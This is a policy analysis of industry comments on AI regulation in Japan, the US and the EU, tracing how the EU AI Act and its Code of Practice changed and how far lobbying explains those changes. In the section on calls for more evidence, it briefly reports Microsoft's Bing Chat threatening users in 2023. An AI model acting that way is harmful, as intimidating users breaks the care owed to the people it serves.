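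Several of the clearest examples are responses to the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft *Principle-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property and Transparency*, published in December 2025. It is a voluntary code for companies that offer generative AI in Japan. A company either follows each principle or explains why it doesn't. Principle 1 is to publish information about its models, its training data and how it protects intellectual property. Principle 2 is to answer questions about training data from people who are taking or preparing legal action. Principle 3 is to answer users who want to know whether the training data contained anything similar to the output they generated.

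### Do companies oppose regulation?

Industry arguments generally don't recur. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper, which set out options for what became the AI Act. The analysis excludes contributions from unidentified respondents (460), private citizens (132) and organisations outside the EU (119), leaving 505 of the original 1,216. Companies and business associations sent 201 of these.

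The questionnaire asked respondents to rate six worries about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). It also asked them to rate six possible mandatory requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and used a statistical model to estimate a typical score for each group of respondents.

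| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and less keen on strict rules, but they still considered the requirements important. Technology companies rated the requirements 4.06 and other businesses rated them 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

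These scores show what respondents thought of regulation in principle, before the Act was drafted and more than two years before ChatGPT. A company can sincerely call human oversight very important and then object to the clauses that would require it. The Japanese consultation produced a similar split. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Principle Code for Generative AI Part 2* reports broad support for transparency among more than 2,000 responses, but significant disagreement about how to implement it.

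### Innovation and the race with rivals

The most general argument is that compliance uses up money and time that would otherwise go into new products, so a country with strict rules will fall behind. It appears in all three jurisdictions:

- **EU, 2020.** The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. In a comment quoted by Tallberg and colleagues, it said this "would have a chilling effect on innovation".
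- **United States, March 2025.** OpenAI, in a comment on the AI Action Plan quoted by Carvão and colleagues, warned of a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation" and weakening American leadership. It asked the federal government to override state laws.
- **Japan, January 2026.** CCIA (2026) said that the draft code could slow the deployment of AI in Japan while the country was trying to catch up with the leading AI economies. It asked for narrower disclosures under Principle 1 and tighter limits on Principles 2 and 3.

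These comments concern binding liability, a collection of state laws and a voluntary code. An argument that applies to all three cannot show which goes too far. To show that, a commenter would need to estimate what a particular duty costs and which products it would delay, and CCIA's Japanese comment estimates neither. Rules can also help innovation by making a market more predictable, and Tallberg and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether rules help innovation more than they hinder it.

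OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws has more substance, because fifty sets of paperwork are expensive even if each is reasonable. But overriding those laws solves the problem only if a federal standard replaces them, since otherwise companies would be freed from the duties themselves as well as the duplicate paperwork.

The innovation argument also appears most often in the press. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news stories, 25 drawn at random from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final AI Act negotiations. They recorded 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, which range from lobbying and hiring former officials to disregarding existing laws. In 49 stories, they also found a narrative that justified such conduct. The claim that regulation stifles innovation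 appeared in 16 stories and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest came third, followed by competitiveness, with 12.

This ranking comes from news stories, so it may not match one based on consultation comments. Protecting trade secrets is central to the Japanese comments but isn't among the 11 narratives that Birhane and colleagues identified, perhaps because journalists rarely report objections to individual clauses. The stories were also difficult to code. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each story chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories and had none in common for 35.

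The figure of 249 includes ordinary lobbying, whether or not the public lost anything, so it is not a count of captured rules either. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes.

### Existing law

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in January 2026 that Japanese law already dealt with the problems the draft code was meant to solve. The Copyright Act lets companies copy works for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in them. Copyright holders can sue over infringing output, and the Code of Civil Procedure lets the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence. BSA therefore asked the government to delete Principles 2 and 3.

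BSA weakens this argument by also saying that no Japanese law requires developers to disclose information about training. Existing law gives copyright holders a remedy, but it may not give them the information they need to decide whether to sue. BSA replies that training data is irrelevant because a court can judge infringement from the output alone. Yet its own list of relevant questions includes whether there is evidence of independent creation, which would be easier to answer if one knew whether the work was in the training data.

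Rights holders also dispute technology companies' accounts of the law. In the reply round of a US Copyright Office inquiry, the Association of American Publishers called the assertions of some technology companies and their investors "flawed and inaccurate" (*Reply Comments*, 2023).

Industry reasonably objected that Principle 2 would apply before a court had looked at the claim, so companies would have to decide for themselves which requests were genuine. CCIA asked for clearer rules on who could make a request, which would solve much of this problem while keeping the principle.

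### Models, uses and definitions

The same model can correct spelling or advise a doctor in an emergency, and the second use is much riskier. Companies therefore argue that duties should depend on the use and fall mainly on the deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use. In March 2025 IBM asked the US government to distinguish clearly between the obligations of developers and deployers, and to control the specific uses that pose the greatest risk. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors", according to Carvão and colleagues.

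This works well for hiring software, because the employer knows the job and the applicants and the model's developer does not. It works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A person who wants to do that will not carry out a deployer's risk assessment, and punishment afterwards comes too late. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may also be unable to test or change the model. It makes more sense to give each duty to whoever can carry it out, which for dangerous capabilities usually means the developer.

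Complaints about definitions are often the most useful comments a drafter receives, because they come with concrete cases. In 2025 BSA objected to the EU's planned guidelines on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. It argued that a company that adapts a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a large model with broad capabilities. The argument is reasonable, since the company may know little about how the original model was trained.

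BSA proposed counting such a company as a provider only if its changes significantly increased both the model's core capabilities and its risks. A company that removes a model's safeguards might escape the duties under that test, because it makes the model more dangerous without making it more capable.

The amended Japanese code raised a similar problem. It excluded certain chatbots that an organisation offers only to its own customers. BSA (2026) pointed out in August that a city hall's chatbot also answers people considering moving there, and a hospital's answers patients' families. It proposed extending the exclusion to people with "specific and identifiable attributes such as prospective customers". BSA is right about the gap, but its wording could cover almost anyone, since almost anyone is a prospective customer of a large shop. The draft's other condition, that the chatbot's output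 must be based only on the organisation's own data, would limit the effect of the wider exclusion.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies that have spent heavily on their training methods don't want rivals to learn about them, and industry groups raise trade secrets as an objection to detailed disclosure rules. In September 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) commented on the planned EU Code of Practice. It supported model cards, which are short documents describing a model, but warned that overly rigid transparency requirements might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. In January 2025, BSA (2025) commented on the EU's template for describing training data and asked for a more general approach that protected trade secrets.

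The security argument is strongest when it relies on specific examples. The Japanese draft called for details of the training process and parameter settings. BSA explained that criminals who knew how a malware detector was tuned could change their software to avoid it. Security companies also train their filters on web addresses, so a criminal who learned that an address was in the training data could infer that the filter had detected it. These examples justify an exemption for security systems, but they give little reason to exempt the training data of an image generator.

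Lawmakers can often meet the trade-secret objection by requiring less detail instead of dropping the disclosure duty. The AI Act does this for its public summary of training content. According to a recital quoted in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. Companies and copyright holders can still disagree about how much detail that means, but a company that still wants a weaker duty ought to say which item in the template would reveal a secret.

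### Voluntary and international standards

International companies don't want to prepare different documents for every country. CCIA asked Japan to accept disclosures that companies had already made under international frameworks, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan has led. Where two frameworks cover the same information, this would remove duplication without depriving the public of information. But an illustrator cannot learn from a general report on a model whether particular drawings were in the training data, so such a report would not replace Principles 2 and 3.

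Companies also often ask governments to rely on voluntary measures. In its comment on the AI Action Plan, ServiceNow, a business software company, asked for voluntary standards for testing and documentation. Yet when Japan proposed a voluntary code, BSA and CCIA objected that it would be compulsory in practice, because the government would list the companies that complied and expect the others to explain themselves. They are right that this creates pressure, but a voluntary code without that pressure may change very little.

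The two associations accept some official guidance. BSA (2024) praised Japan's ministries for drafting the AI Guidelines for Business, and it objected to the later code partly because it found the disclosures too detailed.

Small wording changes can also matter in a voluntary text. The amended Japanese code asked companies to disclose their use of digital watermarks and similar tools "wherever possible". BSA preferred "to the extent reasonably feasible", because no international standard for tracing the origin of content was yet in wide use. BSA's wording would excuse companies from disclosures that were possible but inconvenient, while the original excused them only from impossible ones.

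### Small firms and open-source developers

A legal team that a large company could easily afford could use up much of a start-up's money. True Ventures, a start-up investor, told the US government in March 2025 that algorithmic impact assessments, which examine how an automated system might harm people, were a "gut punch to startups". It also opposed making developers pay for downstream harm.

The cost problem is real, but a company's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A ten-person firm can sell a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. Simpler forms and free official guidance would lower the cost while still protecting those applicants.

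Open-source developers may have no revenue, no staff and no idea who is using their models. *Open Source AI Impact*, a post that urged developers to comment on the Japanese code by 26 January 2026, pointed out that the draft applied even to businesses based abroad if they provided AI in Japan. There is a good case for sparing small open-source projects from answering individual requests. The case for exempting the most capable open models from safety tests before release is much weaker, because developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

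### More time or more evidence

In August 2026 BSA urged Japan not to rush its code into effect, arguing that nobody had thoroughly analysed its possible economic consequences. Similar calls had multiplied in the United States in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that the demand for "evidence-based policy" obviously implied that the bill was not evidence-based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

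*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls to wait for more evidence can delay regulation indefinitely. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades saying that the science was too uncertain to act on. AI companies also control much of the evidence, and governments that wait for proof while letting companies decide what to disclose may never get it. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

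Casper and colleagues propose a solution that separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of them fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

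They also reply to two likely objections. The first is that the measures are too burdensome, and they answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. That is a good answer for those companies, but not for a smaller developer that has made no such promises. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

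The historical parallel shows that calls for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that any particular call is one. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article advocating evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. This is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Several of those authors have since urged governments to make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, which is hard to describe as a delaying tactic.

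A better test of a commenter's intentions is whether it says what evidence would be enough and supports rules that would produce it. BSA does poorly on this test in its August comment. It asked for more analysis before the code took effect, but it also wanted the review of arrangements for protecting intellectual property, which includes a published summary, to happen every five years instead of every year. That would give the public less evidence about how well those arrangements were working.

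### Where companies disagree

Carvão and colleagues closely read 45 of the submissions on the AI Action Plan, most of them from technology companies, investors and trade associations. They found wide agreement that the United States should lead in AI and that Congress or the administration should prevent a patchwork of state laws. Companies disagreed sharply on other subjects.

Companies took different positions on safety testing. Anthropic said that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. OpenAI and Meta put much more emphasis on speed and the dangers of regulation. Microsoft and IBM were in between. They argued that customers would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, but they preferred voluntary measures. IBM, for example, supported voluntary impact assessments for high-risk systems instead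 of compulsory outside audits.

Companies also disagreed about open models. Meta opposed export controls on open weights, saying the controls would help China, and IBM argued that openness lets more people find and fix a model's faults. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights. OpenAI said the country needed both open and closed models. These positions often fit the companies' products. Meta and IBM had released open models, while Anthropic sold access to closed ones.

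A single score for "industry" would therefore be misleading in a study of preference attainment. If a government dropped a testing duty for the most advanced models, Andreessen Horowitz would gain and Anthropic would lose, but averaging their positions might make it look as if neither had much at stake.

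## What changed in the EU AI Act between the first consultation and the 2024 law?

Between the Commission's 2021 proposal and the final law, the EU narrowed the definition of AI and the test for high-risk systems. It also added duties that many companies had opposed, such as publishing a summary of training data. The public comments can explain only some of these changes. Both rounds of consultation had closed by August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers wrote the rules for models like it afterwards.

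### Who took part

The first consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020. The European Commission's results page, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists three topics: support for AI in the economy, options for a legal framework, and safety and liability.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, lists 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent 406, companies and business associations 352, civil society organisations and trade unions 160, academic and research institutions 152, public authorities 73 and others 72. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives a total of over 1,250, which includes position papers sent without the questionnaire. Tallberg and colleagues counted far fewer private citizens, probably because many were among the respondents they could not identify.

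Officials described the respondents as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention", but their views varied widely. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) thought guidance could reinforce existing rules and that existing law already provided many safeguards for facial recognition. Samuel Stolton reported in June 2020 that the rights group Access Now wanted outright bans on some technologies.

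The second round, on the text of the proposal, drew 304 submissions between April and August 2021. Governments commented separately, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists comments from 17 member states on the first 29 articles in a table. The public could see only part of it, starting in January 2022.

### The definition of AI

In the White Paper, the European Commission wanted a definition of AI "sufficiently flexible to accommodate technical progress" but precise enough to give legal certainty. It named data and algorithms as the main elements of AI and noted that hardware could also contain AI.

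The 2021 proposal covered only "software" developed with at least one technique from a list. reuschlaw's *The world's first regulatory framework for AI* summarises the list as machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. Read literally, the last group could include statistical software that banks had used for decades. In comments that the Council of the EU circulated in November 2021, Italy warned that a definition centred on software might also miss AI built into hardware.

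The governments removed statistical approaches from their version in December 2022, and Parliament dropped the list of techniques altogether in June 2023. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) instead describe a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs. An introductory passage of the law excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

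Italy got a definition that is not limited to software, and companies that wanted ordinary programs left out got most of what they wanted. But the new wording closely follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the law states that the definition should match the work of international organisations, so we can't tell from the wording whose comment mattered, if any did. This change is best labelled "narrowed", although the move away from software may bring in a few more systems.

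### The test for high-risk systems

Under the White Paper's two-part test, an AI system was high-risk if it operated in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment scheduler would normally fail the second part, because a fault in it would rarely do serious harm. Recruitment tools and remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces, would always be high-risk. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* called the test clear but warned it might be too simple for complex uses.

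In 2021 the Commission dropped the two-part test and defined high-risk systems by reference to regulated products and a list of uses, as the Act still does. Burri and von Bothmer (2021) wrote in *The New EU Legislation on Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission had drawn the category "rather broadly". A law-firm summary, Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), put the administrative cost for a high-risk system at around 10% of its value.

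Both legislative bodies then sought to exempt minor systems from the list. The governments wanted to exempt a system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted listed systems to count as high-risk only if they posed a "significant risk" of harm. Article 6 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts a listed system if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Software that files job applications by date could qualify, unless it also profiles the applicants. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt and must document their assessment.

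DIGITALEUROPE's 2020 comment pointed in this direction, since it envisaged new liability measures only in specific high-risk cases. The digital rights network EDRi opposed another kind of exemption in its *AI Consultation Response* (2020), arguing that small companies should not get exceptions from fundamental rights. It gave the facial recognition company Clearview AI as an example of a small firm that could cause harm. Lawmakers did not exempt firms because of their size, but they did exempt systems that play only a minor role. They went ahead with that exemption despite a negative legal opinion, according to an October 2023 news headline.

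This provision was "narrowed", and companies gained from it. But the exemption works much like the second part of the test in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, so the idea was there before anyone commented. The hospital scheduler would be a good candidate for the exemption.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which left no obvious place for general-purpose models. The best account of how lawmakers filled this gap is *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. It uses process tracing, with sources that include the drafts, position papers, meeting records and news reports.

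| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Draft by the governments, under Slovenia's chairmanship | Not covered unless it has, or becomes part of a system with, a purpose the Act regulates |
| June 2022 | Draft by the governments, under France | Must meet some high-risk requirements before release, unless the provider rules out all high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | The governments' agreed position | Details left to a later act, due 18 months after the law takes effect |
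| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Strict duties on "foundation models", Parliament's term for the broadest and most powerful models |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all models, more for those with systemic risk |

The French draft of June 2022 soon drew objections. In July, Google told the Commission that some of the high-risk requirements would be difficult or impossible for a model's developer to meet. In September, BSA and technology associations from France, Greece and the Czech Republic also objected, and AI Sweden, a national AI centre, raised concerns about smaller firms. At the end of that month, the governments postponed deciding the details.

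Some of the other possible causes came too late to explain the change made in September. The US government sent its paper supporting the companies in October, and 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, wrote in November to ask for the whole section to be removed. The November letter also failed in its main aim, because the governments kept the section.

Parliament's June 2023 text went in the opposite direction. It required developers of foundation models, including open-source ones, to identify and reduce risks, control the quality of their training data and write extensive documentation. More than 150 European executives responded with an open letter warning of disproportionate costs.

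By then the American companies no longer agreed on what to ask for. Microsoft accepted most of the documentation duties and proposed a threshold based on computing power, so that the strictest rules would apply only to advanced models. Google argued in October that such tiers might be a poor guide to risk. Two young developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, wanted the law to regulate applications instead of models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding duties on foundation models and proposed a code of conduct.

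The Commission suggested a compromise with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The negotiators settled on 10^25, which is stricter because it covers models trained with a tenth as much computation. Wang reports that only GPT-4 exceeded that threshold at the time. In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, Arda (2024) considers the criteria for systemic risk too high and criticises the exceptions for open-source models.

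The duties on general-purpose models were "strengthened" compared with the 2021 proposal, which had none, but "narrowed" compared with Parliament's text. The three governments did not get the voluntary system they had asked for, since every provider of these models now has some binding duties.

### Copyright and training data

The White Paper's requirements for training data concerned safety and fundamental rights, not copyright. One was that the data should be broad enough to cover dangerous situations.

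Copyright entered the text through Parliament, which had already adopted a resolution on AI and copyright in October 2020. Its June 2023 position required developers of generative models to publish a summary of training data "protected under copyright law". Wang found that Microsoft, Meta and BSA objected. Microsoft accepted the duties to write documentation and set up a compliance system but specifically rejected this one. Meta said the AI Act was the wrong place to manage copyright. In November 2023, Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, also opposed disclosing training data.

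None of them got what they wanted. The 2024 law requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", which covers all training content, not only copyrighted material. Developers therefore don't have to decide which of billions of items are under copyright, but they must disclose more. The law also added a duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not from either of these.

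Both provisions were "strengthened". Wang follows the technology companies much more closely than the copyright holders, so the thesis shows who failed to stop these duties but not who persuaded Parliament to propose them.

### Other duties that industry did not want

The White Paper treated remote biometric identification as high-risk but did not propose to ban it. The 2021 proposal prohibited three practices by Inside Global Tech's count. The 2024 law lists eight, and the 2026 amendment raised that number. One of the new bans covers building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, the practice that made Clearview AI notorious. EDRi used Clearview as its example in 2020, but so many campaigners talked about the company that EDRi's comment alone is weak evidence of its influence. The bans were "strengthened" in the direction rights groups wanted.

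Parliament also added a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation would have to work out whom it might affect and how it might harm them. Parliament wanted nearly all deployers to do this, but the final duty applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer using a hiring tool is therefore usually exempt.

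| Provision | Change from the 2021 proposal | Change from Parliament's 2023 position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Narrowed | Narrowed slightly |
| High-risk test | Narrowed | Similar aim, but with set conditions for exemption |
| General-purpose models | Strengthened | Narrowed |
| Training-data summary | Strengthened | Strengthened |
| Copyright policy | Strengthened | Strengthened |
| Rights impact assessment | Strengthened | Narrowed |

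Any measure of preference attainment here depends on the starting point. A study starting in April 2021 would find that model developers lost ground, because they ended up with duties nobody had proposed at that point, while one starting in June 2023 would find that they won major concessions.

### Did company lobbying cause the changes?

Lobbying plausibly explains some of the edits. The governments postponed the details on general-purpose models soon after companies complained, and the final threshold resembles what Microsoft had requested. But lobbying doesn't explain the training-data summary well, because that duty became broader even though large American companies and a favoured European start-up all opposed it. Lobbying is also a poor explanation for the bans and the impact assessment, though companies may have helped to limit the assessment.

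Wang's version of the theory is more specific. American companies lobbied heavily until June 2023, but Parliament toughened its text anyway. Mistral and Aleph Alpha then became active, and within six months the negotiators had backed away from the tougher text. Wang tests three advantages the smaller firms may have had over Google and Microsoft: better access, different messages and greater credibility.

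Different messages are a poor explanation, because both groups warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. Access seems a better explanation. Aleph Alpha met members of the German government at least 12 times between June and November 2023, and Mistral's head of public affairs, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. Wang also argues that the two firms seemed more credible because they stood for Europe's hopes of technological independence. Wang admits that the evidence for this is indirect.

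The account has several problems. By Wang's own evidence, the American companies had some influence before June 2023, since the governments had already softened their draft in 2022. That softer draft was still the governments' position when they began negotiating with Parliament. One would expect any negotiation to produce a final text somewhere between the two sides' positions, even without Mistral.

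The smaller firms' requests also overlapped with those of the larger ones. Google and Mistral both wanted the rules to concentrate on the most capable models, so the outcome can't show which of them the negotiators listened to. France and Germany may have wanted to protect their national AI industries whatever the firms told them, in which case the meetings would have resulted from government policy rather than caused it.

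The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the two firms plausibly helped to weaken the duties on models. They had unusually good access to their governments, which then demanded something close to what the firms wanted. Their access does not explain the copyright provisions, on which Mistral lost, or the changes to the definition and the high-risk test, which Wang does not trace.

### Did legal drafting filter out the comments?

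Lake (2026) proposes a different mechanism in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Because a law has to specify who must do what and who will check, requests that already specify this can enter the text, while broad appeals to ethics or innovation are dropped, whoever makes them.

Lake started with 440 position papers from the White Paper consultation and kept 326 after removing those in unsuitable languages or with too little content. Software searched each sentence for set word patterns and assigned matching sentences to themes such as innovation, fundamental rights or governance. Only about 9% of sentences matched. Lake then sorted the papers into six groups by their mix of themes and compared each group's mix with those of the White Paper and the 2024 law.

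Non-governmental organisations wrote 43.5% of the papers in the group that emphasised rights, but businesses wrote about 14.5%, so the groups did not divide neatly into industry and its critics. Between the White Paper and the law, the text moved furthest away from the groups concerned with industry's needs and innovation and least from the group concerned with technical governance, with the rights group in between.

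This challenges the idea that the best-funded commenters always win, but the method measures which subjects commenters discuss, not what positions they take. A company that calls an audit duty excessive and a charity that calls it too weak are both writing about governance. If the law contains an audit duty, both comments will score as closer to it, although only one commenter got what it wanted. A law also nearly always contains more about procedures and authorities than a discussion paper does, so part of the shift would have appeared even without any comments.

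The theory explains the bans quite well, since "prohibit this practice" is easy to turn into law. It also helps explain why concern for fundamental rights became an assessment that particular organisations must carry out. It explains the rules on general-purpose models poorly. The duties Parliament proposed were already in legal form when the negotiators cut them back, and a threshold of 10^26 is no harder to enforce than one of 10^25. The high-risk test changed in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts, since a fixed list is easier to enforce than an exemption that depends on whether a risk is "significant".

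Lake acknowledges that the thesis cannot establish cause, because it covers only the beginning and end of the process. But Lake also says the pattern was already visible in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the thesis does not analyse.

### How far to trust the two theses

Wang's student thesis is valuable because it puts in sequence drafts and letters that few others have assembled, and a reader can check most of it against the originals. It is less dependable on details. Wang describes the training threshold as operations per second, when it is a total number of operations, and cites a statement from September 2022 as evidence of BSA's position in July 2023. Wang also lists the rights impact assessment among the clauses that negotiators mostly weakened or deleted, without making clear that a version of it is in the law.

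Lake's thesis has a similar weakness on an important point. The text says that all the groups became less similar to the official documents over time, but the caption to the relevant chart says that negative values mean more similarity. Only the text's reading fits the calculation.

Wang's dates are good evidence of which requests came too late to matter, as Lake's groups are that commenters did not split simply by sector. But neither thesis alone can establish cause. To show that Mistral changed the French position, or that drafters discarded a request because they could not make it enforceable, a researcher would need the governments' and drafters' own records of why they acted.

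## What happened to the safety commitments in the EU Code of Practice?

The safety part of the EU Code of Practice became weaker in some places and firmer in others. Between the second draft (December 2024) and the final text (July 2025), the drafters took discrimination off the list of risks that every company must address. They also cut back the publication of safety documents and reduced whistleblower protection to an example of good practice. But they set deadlines for reporting serious incidents and made it harder for a company to skip outside testing.

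The drafters explained many of the early changes in notes that describe what commenters asked for. The final text has no such notes, so the causes of the last changes are harder to trace.

### Who wrote it and who commented

The AI Office required the Code's 13 expert drafters to have no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on company governance. The roughly 1,000 other participants could only comment.

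The safety part applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs assumed this would mean 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the Act's computing threshold at about 33 in July 2025, though one company can have several.

| Version | Published | Comments closed | Comments received | Safety commitments |
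|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 | 17 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 | 19 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | No figure given | 16 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | | 10 |

An earlier consultation, held before the first draft, drew 427 submissions. The AI Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, but the drafters finished about ten weeks late.

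The drafters had only three weeks between the close of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that an unchanged provision might be one they had not yet dealt with. A provision's presence in that December draft therefore does not necessarily mean that the drafters had considered and rejected the objections to it. The longest gap came at the end, when more than three months passed between the last comments and the final text, with no public draft in between.

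### Are the comments public?

The Commission does not appear to have published participants' written replies to the online survey. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) reproduces the first-round form, which asked respondents what kind of organisation they were, so officials could have sorted the replies by group. The published drafts give only totals, though the second also briefly describes what "providers" or "some respondents" wanted, without naming anyone.

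Outsiders can read only the replies that respondents published, such as the trade association ACT's (2024) answers to the first survey. This skews the public record, because campaign groups benefit from showing supporters what they asked for, while a developer that wants less testing has little reason to publicize that. Outsiders therefore know the large developers' requests mainly through the drafters' paraphrases, and can't tell whether a request from "providers" came from one company or ten.

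### What the number of commitments hides

The number of safety commitments fell from 19 in the second draft to 10 in the final text, mostly because the drafters reorganised commitments rather than dropping them. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 safety commitments, six more than the final text. Four of those six became parts of other commitments: assessment throughout a model's life, reviews of a company's safety policy, notices to the AI Office and outside assessment. The drafters also merged documentation with public disclosure. Only the commitment on whistleblowers stopped being a commitment at all.

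The earlier rise in the number of safety measures was just as misleading. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 17, and the second draft had 19, partly because the drafters split one measure on safeguards into two.

The third draft also dropped all the performance indicators, a loss that a count of commitments doesn't show. The second draft had nearly 50 of them in its safety part, many with numerical targets. One would have had large companies devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety work. Another would have required that 80% of the tests used for the highest level of risk be state of the art. The drafters had called the indicators preliminary, and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

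The next table compares the final text with the second draft because the first was, in its drafters' words, "light in detail".

| Provision | Second draft | Final text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must address | Five | Four, without discrimination | Narrowed |
| Rule on when to stop | Describe the conditions for not going ahead | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Strengthened |
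| Timing of full assessments | During training, before any use, then every six months | Before release, after major changes and, for the most capable models, usually every six months | Narrowed |
| Outside testing before release | Only if the company can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | By default, with two exceptions | Strengthened |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days | Strengthened |
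| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Examples of a healthy culture | Made optional |
| Security of model weights | An outside benchmark | The company's own goal, above a minimum | Narrowed |
| Public disclosure | Safety policy and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary | Narrowed |

### The list of risks and the dispute over fundamental rights

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated research part of loss of control, which left five risks, and restricted the discrimination risk to illegal discrimination.

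The third draft moved discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", alongside other risks to fundamental rights. The four risks that remained compulsory form the basis of *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample company policy from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but wrote that these were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as EU privacy law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quotes this reason and rejects it. It argues that existing laws do not deal with rights risks that come from the model itself. It also cites research on a dialect spoken in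 the United States, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but had more hidden bias against its speakers.

CDT (2025) also published a joint letter from civil society groups that month. The groups pointed out that the third draft's commitment to outside assessment covered only the systemic risks a company had identified, so a company that ignored an optional risk would also avoid outside assessment of it. They added that a major international scientific report on AI safety had acknowledged that general-purpose models pose risks to fundamental rights.

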